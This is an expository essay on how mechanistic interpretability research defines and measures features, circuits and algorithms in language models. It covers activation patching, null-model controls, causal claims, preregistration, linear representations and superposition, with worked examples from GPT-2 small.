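# Defining and measuring features, circuits and compositional structure in neural networks

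## Features, circuits and operational definitions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Researchers often compare the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program without its source code. Chris Olah wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the network's learned parameters correspond to the compiled program, and the numbers it computes while running correspond to the computer's memory. The hard part is working out which pieces of that memory act as variables and what each variable stands for.

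Researchers describe their findings by saying that a network contains features and circuits, that it carries out algorithms, or that its parts compose. These terms don't specify what to measure, so two groups can use the same word, measure different things, and seem to disagree or, worse, seem to agree.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with the input. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the previous one. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number.

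Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, handles sentences of this type, and researchers in the field have kept using the example since.

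The model begins by giving each token a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that each position carries through the network. Every layer adds two contributions to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

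$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final residual stream is the starting list of numbers plus everything the layers added, so it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

The $\mathrm{Attn}$ term is a sum over attention heads, the components that move information between positions. At each position $t$, a head assigns a share $A_{t,t'}$ to every position $t'$ up to and including $t$. The shares add up to 1, and the head writes

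$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'},$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weight matrices. A head that gives most of its share at the final "to" to the position of "Mary" can copy information about that name to the place where the model needs it. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ term (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as "replace negative numbers by zero", and multiplies by a second matrix.

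After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token it knows. A convenient summary of behaviour on the example is the logit difference,

$$\Delta = \text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)}.$$

Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name across 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The correct name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns some probability to other words.

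We can draw the whole calculation as a graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output enters the second's input. Because everything passes through the residual stream, every head can influence every head in later layers. GPT-2 small therefore has 9,504 head-to-head edges, plus those that involve MLP layers.

### Ablation and activation patching

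The graph shows what could influence what. To find out what does, researchers interfere with the calculation while it runs.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, the crudest choice being zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and they pointed out that zero is arbitrary because later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that there is a name at a given position, but removes information about which name it is and whether it is a repeat.

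A drop in performance after an ablation shows that the component matters, but not what it contributes. The activations at "John" also reflect that the text is English and that the word is a name, and losing any of this information could make the answer wrong. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another input that differs in only one respect.

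On the example it goes like this. Run the model on the original sentence and save the activations. Then run it on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", where the right answer is "John", but overwrite the output of one head with the saved value. Let the rest of the calculation proceed, and see how far the answer moves back towards "Mary". A common score is

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}.$$

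Suppose that $\Delta$ is 3.5 on the original sentence, −3.5 on the altered one and 0.7 after the patch. Then $P = 4.2/7 = 0.6$, so patching this one head restores 60% of the difference.

What a patch reveals depends on the altered sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the options for this task:

| Names in the altered sentence | Expected answer | What the patch can trace |
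|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | the identity and the position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | its identity only, since it still comes second |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | no single name | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | no single name | everything specific to the task |

Patching original activations into the altered run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching altered activations into the original run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments. They can identify different components, as two arrangements found in transformers show. In the first, component C responds only if both A and B carry the right signal. Denoising A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the wrong signal, so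 an investigator who only denoises will miss both. Noising either one breaks the behaviour and so reveals its role. In the second arrangement, C needs only one of the two signals. Denoising either component then restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no effect, because the other still carries the right signal.

Patching can also mislead when the saved activation does not fit the context it is patched into, or when the information is spread over many components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends control experiments that patch unrelated activations. If these patches change the answer just as much, the original result is weak evidence.

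### One word, several measurements

Informally, a feature is a unit of representation inside a network, such as whatever encodes "this name has already occurred". A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that one can state without mentioning the network, such as "list the names, cross out any that occur twice, give the one that is left". Composition is the way parts combine into a larger representation or computation. Closure means either everything one can build by repeatedly combining a given set of parts, or the property that one can predict what happens next from a description without lower-level detail.

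None of these sentences tells an experimenter what to measure. The trouble is plainest with "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four different objects that go by the name:

1. A neuron, which one measures by reading its activation.
2. A direction, a fixed vector $v$ in the space of activations. Its strength is how far the activation $a$ extends along it, $v \cdot a$.
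3. A dictionary element, one of the vectors that a sparse autoencoder has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and the strength of the element is its coefficient in the sum.
4. A circuit node, a part of a subnetwork that interventions have implicated in a behaviour. The natural measure is the change in output when someone removes or replaces it.

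A toy example shows how much the measured value of a feature can depend on its definition. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activation $a = (3, 1)$. The first neuron's activation is 3, and the projection of $a$ onto the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Now suppose a dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $v$, and we write $a$ as the sum of these elements with the smallest total of coefficients, which is roughly what sparse autoencoder training rewards. That sum is $2.25\,(1,0) + 1.25\,v$, with a total of 3.5, compared with 4 for the two neurons alone. The coefficient of $v$ is 1.25, less than half its projection, because $(1,0)$ accounts for the rest. If the later layers respond only to the part of the activation along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v$, then removing $1.25\,v$ has an effect of 0 on them. Four people could therefore use the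 label "repeated name" and report 3, 2.6, 1.25 and 0 for the same sentence.

General definitions do not settle what counts as a feature. In their main text, Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a representation and leave experiments to determine whether it is meaningful. Barez and colleagues also require the structure to predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on it. A direction that nobody has intervened on is therefore a feature under the first definition but only a candidate under the second. Olah calls a satisfying definition "surprisingly hard" and discusses several. Defining a feature as a meaningful property that people can put into words excludes features that humans do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". He also considers defining features as the properties a network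 would dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. This is appealing but does not give experimenters a test they can run on the network they have.

The other terms are ambiguous too. The circuits of Wang and colleagues have attention heads as nodes, whereas an earlier line of work used features as nodes, so in that work any ambiguity about what a feature is also applies to what a circuit is. Whether changes to a model compose also depends on the operation. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits to a model's weights fail to combine, and other work in which task vectors, the weight changes produced by extra training on one task, combine by addition.

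### Operational definitions

Physicists faced this problem a century ago. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges broke down. To devise new ones, he had to ask what "pressure" meant where the old gauges did not work. He answered in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it. An operational definition, in this sense, defines a concept by stating how to measure it.

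Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip. Bridgman held that these two procedures define, strictly speaking, two different concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he allowed the concepts to share a name if the procedures give the same result, within experimental error, wherever both apply.

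An operational definition gives a number that two laboratories can both obtain. The claim "this head matters for the John and Mary task" is open to argument, but anyone with the model and the sentences can check that replacing the head's output at the last position with its mean over a stated set of three-name sentences lowers the average logit difference by 1.2. The drawback is that changing the procedure may change the concept. If a second experimenter replaces the output with zero instead of the mean, the number will usually change, and it is then unclear whether the two experimenters disagree about the head or have measured different things.

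Bridgman's condition is a useful test for the four kinds of feature. If the direction is $(1, 0)$, its strength equals the activation of the first neuron, so the two procedures agree. If all the vectors in a dictionary have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the coefficient of each equals its strength as a direction. But the vectors cannot all be at right angles if there are more of them than the space has dimensions, and sparse autoencoders normally have many more. The procedures agree only in special cases, so their numbers need to be compared before they are given the same name.

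Few people still defend operationalism as a theory of what words mean, and philosophers and psychologists commonly regard it as extreme. Researchers still define terms by how they measure them, without accepting the theory. But an exact procedure can measure something of no interest. Joshi and colleagues also require researchers to name the quantity that would answer their question before asking whether the procedure measures it.

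### Levels of description

People can also misunderstand each other when their measurements are sound, because they describe the same system at different levels. The standard scheme of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how a physical system carries out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes at the three levels as the theory of addition, the rule of adding the last digits first and carrying, and wires and transistors.

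For the John and Mary sentence, the computational description is "predict who receives the drink". At least two algorithms fit this description. One crosses out any name that occurs twice. Another discards the most recent name and picks from the others. Both answer "Mary", and they differ only on a sentence like "John and Mary … Alice gave", where the first rule leaves all three names and the second rules out Alice. The implementation is what each head does, and many arrangements of heads could carry out either rule.

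*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. Most of the field's tools therefore work at this level, but many of its main claims are about algorithms, and those claims need separate evidence. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had an extra fourth level between algorithm and hardware for the particular mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, which is arguably where circuits belong.

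Researchers have disputed whether different networks learn the same method for modular addition (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction, since networks with different circuits could still share a more abstract solution.

The field also doesn't agree on what counts as a mechanistic description. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) find no shared formal definition, only working assumptions that activations hold the state of internal variables, that layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a candidate definition,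 which requires, among other things, that an explanation be causal and falsifiable. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that researchers use the word for anything from causal claims about a network's internal representations to any interpretability research. The strictest definition they describe requires a complete causal path from input to output, and most of the early work that made the field well known would not meet it.

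## Stating a claim before testing it

Researchers can measure an effect exactly and still interpret it in several ways. Suppose ablating an attention head lowers the average logit difference by 1.2. The head might copy the right name, suppress the wrong one, or do something that only looks relevant on the sentences tested. A researcher who chooses among these explanations after seeing the result will nearly always find one that fits.

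### Two senses of "post hoc"

Researchers apply post hoc methods, such as activation patching and sparse autoencoders, to a network after training, instead of designing the network to be readable from the start. This is harmless in itself, and it lets them repeat the analysis without retraining the network.

A post hoc interpretation is a meaning that someone assigns to a component after seeing its behaviour, without a test that could have refuted it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls such claims "postdiction" and warns that presenting them as predictions makes false positives more likely. "Post hoc" can also describe a method applied to a network after training. Such a method can test a claim fixed in advance, and people can still make up post hoc interpretations of a network designed to be transparent.

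Such stories are easy to find because networks have so many parts. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned 10,000 features, none of which has anything to do with repeated names. A researcher checks whether each feature's strength correlates with the presence of a repeated name, and accepts any correlation that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The expected number of false hits is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500.$$

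If 10,000 features are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false hit, the probability of no false hits is $0.95^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-223}$. About 500 false hits are expected, and the strongest will typically have a p-value near 1 in 10,000, far below the 5% threshold. Someone who shows only that feature, with a few well-chosen sentences, will have a convincing figure even though the result is due to chance.

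Even if 20 of the 10,000 features do track repeated names and the test catches them all, the researcher gets about 519 hits, of which 96% are false. Testing each feature against 20 candidate labels makes the problem worse, because it involves 200,000 comparisons and produces about 10,000 false hits, an average of one per feature.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.000005 here, and keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. Both need a complete count of the comparisons, and few people keep track of the labels they considered and dropped. A researcher can avoid the need for this count by choosing the best feature and its label on one set of sentences, then testing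 only that pair on a new set, which is a single comparison.

### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons, they found areas of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations.

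Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has this problem in a more serious form. Their equivalent of the dead salmon was BERT, an older language model, with random, untrained weights. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it and found that some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, also achieved nontrivial accuracy.

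Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but not effects that are large compared with chance and just as large in an untrained network. Random layers transform their input but preserve much of its information, so a probe may still detect that the review contained the word "awful". An above-chance score then shows only that the information was in the input.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose testing every explanation against a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed structure is absent by construction. Let $T$ be the explanation's score on the real network, for instance the probe's accuracy. Apply the same method to $B$ null networks, giving scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and compute

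$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $\hat p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty random networks are enough for $\hat p$ to fall below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

The test was applied to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each. In BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test did not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe tested the claim that Pythia-160m, a small open language model, represents where places are. Here the random networks kept the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode each token), and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the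 variance in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. The claim passed the test, but the trained layers contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A failed test shows only that the trained network has no detectable advantage over the null. The layer may still contain the information. Comparing against random weights tests whether training mattered, while comparing against a partly trained network tests whether the structure appeared late in training. Sparse autoencoders also need such baselines because they find interpretable-looking features even in random networks.

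An older control for probes changes the labels instead of the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 4 points. Joshi and colleagues recount that probes did reach high accuracy on random labels. They also describe a 2021 experiment that removed from BERT's activations the information that part-of-speech probes use. BERT still predicted words almost as well, so it may have made little use of that information even though it was present.

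### What the evidence licenses

A result can beat every null model and still fall short of the claim built on it. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating three things:

1. The estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is how well one can decode a concept. How much the output changes when someone alters the concept is a different estimand.
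2. The class of interventions, meaning which changes to the network would reveal that quantity.
3. The equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of an equivalence class. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If either node is set to zero, the other still reproduces the behaviour. These ablations cannot distinguish between the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}, so a report should list all three. Further interventions can narrow the class. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out {B} because A has no effect in that circuit. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will narrow the class, and exhaustive searches of toy networks have found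 many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues match claims with evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Their running example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $h$ be the representation at some layer.

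Claims on the rung of association rest only on observation, and the test is whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Suppose the model refuses half of all prompts, but 95% of those for which $h$ is high along some direction. This shows that one can decode refusal from this layer, but not that the layer computes it. Earlier layers might detect violent wording, which raises $h$ along that direction and separately causes the refusal.

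To test an interventional claim, the experimenter sets the activation $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. If refusals rise from 50% to 90%, then changing $h$ changes refusal under the conditions tested. Other pathways may have the same effect, so this result does not show that $h$ is the only refusal mechanism. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

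A counterfactual question is about a single run of the model, so its answer supports claims about that run only. For example, after a jailbreak $x_0$ has worked, one can ask which value $\tilde h$, substituted for $h$, would have made the model refuse the same prompt, written $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1$.

Intervention and counterfactual are harder to distinguish for networks than for patients in a medical trial, because one can rerun the same prompt with $h$ replaced and observe the result. Joshi and colleagues hold that this isn't enough to establish a counterfactual without a model of what should stay fixed while $h$ changes. However, they classify interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs and compare the result with an algorithm's prediction, as counterfactual evidence in their checklist but as intervention in the codebook for their survey of papers. Association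 and intervention are much easier to distinguish, and papers that rely on probing alone most often overstate their results by treating an association as evidence of what an intervention would do.

The survey covered 186 claims in 50 papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is rough because language models labelled the claims, and it ranged from 34% to 66% when other models repeated the labelling. The verb "encodes" counts as a top-level causal claim in the codebook but only as a claim of association in the checklist.

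Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten hand-picked papers for a section stating the assumptions under which the causal claim follows, and found that none had one. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Half of the ten papers offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separating it from these assumptions. Lin and Liu also examined 30 papers, but only through titles, abstracts and publication details, which are weak evidence of what the full papers disclose.

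### Represented or used, relevant or responsible

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the longer experience of neuroscience and propose six principles:

- P0: Every inference depends on how one measured.
- P1: The unit of explanation, whether neuron, feature or circuit, is itself a hypothesis.
- P2: Information that a network represents is not necessarily information that it uses.
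- P3: Showing that a component matters causally does not show what it does.
- P4: Knowing what each component does leaves open how the components depend on one another.
- P5: Look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, then reconsider the choice of unit.

P2 covers the gap that the part-of-speech experiment exposed. The same gap exists in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it. To show that the information is used, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it and checking that later stages change as expected.

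P3 applies even after a successful intervention. Zebra finches' singing breaks down immediately when experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region, but recovers after they permanently destroy it. The sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, so the immediate effect overstated the region's own role in singing. In language models, ablating a head can instead understate its role, because later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

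The remedy is to state the operation that a component supposedly performs and derive a prediction that rival accounts don't share. For example, the head whose ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.2 might copy "Mary" or suppress "John". If it copies "Mary", ablating it should lower Mary's logit and leave John's roughly unchanged. If it suppresses "John", ablating it should raise John's logit and leave Mary's roughly unchanged. The logit difference falls by 1.2 in both cases, so measuring only the difference can't distinguish them.

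P4 requires interventions on combinations. In mice preparing a movement, silencing the motor planning area in one hemisphere disturbed its activity, which soon recovered. When the area was silenced in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. The two results together, but neither alone, pointed to partly redundant modules that can restore each other.

### A protocol

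These recommendations amount to writing down eight things before running the decisive test. The example is the claim that a particular head in GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Unit | the head's output at the last position |
| Metric | mean change in John's logit and in Mary's logit, recorded separately |
| Input range | English sentences with two names, one of them repeated; no claim about other text |
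| Intervention | replace the output with its mean over sentences with three different names |
| Null model | 100 random changes to the head's output, each as large as the real one |
| Threshold | the repeated name's logit rises by at least 0.5, and by more than in all 100 null runs |
| Refuting prediction | the claim fails if the rise is smaller, or if the right name's logit falls by more than the repeated name's rises |
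| Discovery and test data | choose the head on half of the sentence templates; test once on the other half, with new names |

If the real change beats all 100 random ones, $\hat p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. Méloux and colleagues would add the remaining error and the uncertainty across seeds and datasets. Joshi and colleagues' checklist also has a line for alternatives not ruled out.

The easiest part of a claim to leave vague is the prediction whose failure would refute it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as falsifiable if it yields testable predictions, but competing explanations can predict the same thing on familiar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation system whose handling of gender has two possible explanations, that it uses gender directly or that it uses profession as a stand-in. Both are reproducible, and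 they can only be told apart by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Predictions about intermediate steps also help. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match.

### Preregistration

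Preregistration means recording predictions and an analysis plan before seeing the data. According to *Reproducibility*, AI research venues do not require it, but some interpretability researchers have begun to do it.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) stated predictions before testing them in a study of how a small language model learns and then loses a rule. Midway through training, the model correctly continued "Sue cried because" with "she" 94% of the time; later in the same run, its accuracy fell to almost zero. They saved each prediction in a version-control system, which keeps a history of every change, before reading the relevant data, and they released the record with the paper. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, either because a measurement did not meet its own preconditions or because an edit to the training text had damaged unrelated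 abilities. In one informative failure, they had predicted that adding sentences that support the rule would bring it back, but it did not come back in any run. They also trained replication runs from three further seeds, which took about 8 of the project's 36 hours of GPU time, and left them unexamined for a later test.

Preregistration can be partial. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how researchers score automated explanations of neurons, set its analysis plan after a pilot on 40 neurons and before extending the study to 400. It lists the analyses that were not preregistered.

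A procedure fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Li and Sreedhar's registered method for counting supporting sentences missed every girl's name in the web text. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a tiny transformer that checks brackets. Three were almost certain to be met. One compared the network's weights with a description built from those same weights, and two compared a measured effect with a formula that equals it by a mathematical identity. The fourth, on the network's outputs, was not met, with an error 1.74 times the limit. McCann reports all this openly, and the thresholds did become real tests when applied across separately trained networks, which failed them. A useful precaution is to run the procedure first on a case where the claim is false, because a threshold that is met there can't support the claim.

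### Is this too strict?

Some researchers will object that nobody can preregister a discovery. Many findings start when someone browsing activations notices something odd, and requiring hypotheses in advance could stop that. Researchers in other fields report that preregistration adds stress and lengthens projects, though on the whole they recommend it.

None of the proposals requires researchers to state a claim in advance while they are still exploring. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage it. The requirement applies once someone presents the idea as a finding. It is also easier to meet in interpretability than in most sciences. A neuroscientist who has used up the data on exploration needs new subjects, whereas an interpretability researcher can often write another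 thousand sentences and run the model again.

The objection to identifiability is more serious, because if many explanations always fit, requiring a unique one could mean rejecting nearly all current work. Neel Nanda and other pragmatists propose judging methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the stand-in but fail at the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which fail when the data change. A pragmatist can answer that testing on the changed data exposes this failure without any theory of identifiability. However, such tests cover only the changes someone thought to test, and miss conditions that arise only after deployment.

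When the evidence does not single out one explanation, Méloux and colleagues ask for the whole set of explanations that survive. For Joshi and colleagues, how precisely a representation must be identified depends on the task. Classifying inputs requires recovering the representation only up to transformations that keep the classes linearly separable, steering a model's behaviour requires the right subspace, and editing one stored fact requires the individual element. A researcher who claims only that a direction helps to detect refusals on a stated set of prompts therefore needs much less evidence than one who claims to have found the refusal mechanism.

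## Deciding what counts as a feature and extracting it

The first entry in the protocol is the unit, which is hardest to specify when the claim is about a feature. Someone studying how GPT-2 small represents French text can look for a neuron, a direction, a dictionary element or several other kinds of unit. Each has its own extraction procedure, and a result that is wrong under one definition may be correct under another.

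### Properties and neurons

Most people start from a property they already recognise, such as a text being in French. They collect texts with and without the property, record the activations, and either train a probe to separate the two groups or subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a two-part test. A candidate feature must activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the output. A candidate for French fails if it also responds to Spanish, or if it tracks French perfectly but has no effect on what the model writes.

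They examined sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with this standard in mind. Steering the output with these features sometimes worked, but success depended on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart.

Recognisable properties also have no fixed boundaries. Lewis Smith (2024) asks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle that. Networks may also use properties that nobody has noticed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that chemists don't yet understand. Barez and colleagues therefore count any distinct, reusable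 unit of information as a concept, whether or not people can name it. But nobody can label examples of a concept they don't know, so the search for such features has to start from the network.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. Extraction is easy and consists of recording the neuron's activation on many texts and reading the ones where it is highest. This makes sense only where something distinguishes neurons from all other directions. In the middle of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating all its activations and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them would change every individual number but leave the network's outputs the same. Interpreting one number in the residual stream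 is therefore usually a mistake, even if its top texts look coherent.

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Neurons that respond to only one concept seem to be rare in large language models. A researcher who reads only the twenty texts that activate a neuron most strongly may name it after one of its concepts and miss the others.

### Directions

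The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions, which need not line up with neurons. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $x_i$, the activation is

$$a = \sum_i x_i w_i.$$

The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, as only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

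One reason to expect linear representations is that most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron can respond to a direction in the previous layer in a single step. Reading off a nonlinearly represented feature would take more layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and argues that directions with the same meaning in every context are necessary in models whose parts communicate through linear maps. It also distinguishes two ways researchers put "linear" into practice. Probing measures a property along a direction, while steering adds the direction to the activations to change behaviour.

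Barez and colleagues require a feature to have a causal effect, so a direction that predicts whether text is French but has no effect when added to the model's activations doesn't count as a feature by their standard. A direction that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect, such as the one that can make a chat model refuse or comply, may still not be the concept's only representation.

Smith separates a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. Successful probes and steering experiments support the weak version but provide little evidence about the strong one, because researchers who look for directions will mostly find directions. Barez and colleagues list several apparent exceptions, including features that several interacting subspaces share.

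### Superposition

A space with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 small's residual stream, has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that by using directions that are nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too.

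Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in a small network. They generated lists of features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each of which is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises the squared error $(x_i - x_i')^2$, weighted by each feature's importance.

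With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

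We can see why from a network that stores two features in opposite directions along a single dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If only the first feature is active, with $x = (0.8, 0)$, then $h = 0.8$, and the ReLU turns $(0.8, -0.8)$ into the correct output, $(0.8, 0)$. If both are active, with $x = (0.8, 0.5)$, then $h = 0.3$ and the network outputs $(0.3, 0)$, which is badly wrong. But if each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, both are active on only 1% of inputs, whereas a network that stored only the first feature would lose the second on 10% of inputs.

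Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature. The toy experiment also starts with an answer to "what is a feature?", because its inputs are built from known features, but nobody has a list of the features in a large language model.

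Superposition fits one of the definitions Olah considered, in which features are the properties that would each get their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. On this view, a small network is a noisy imitation of that larger one. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Smith objects that it assumes the world divides into such properties and that a big network would give each its own neuron, both of which need to be shown.

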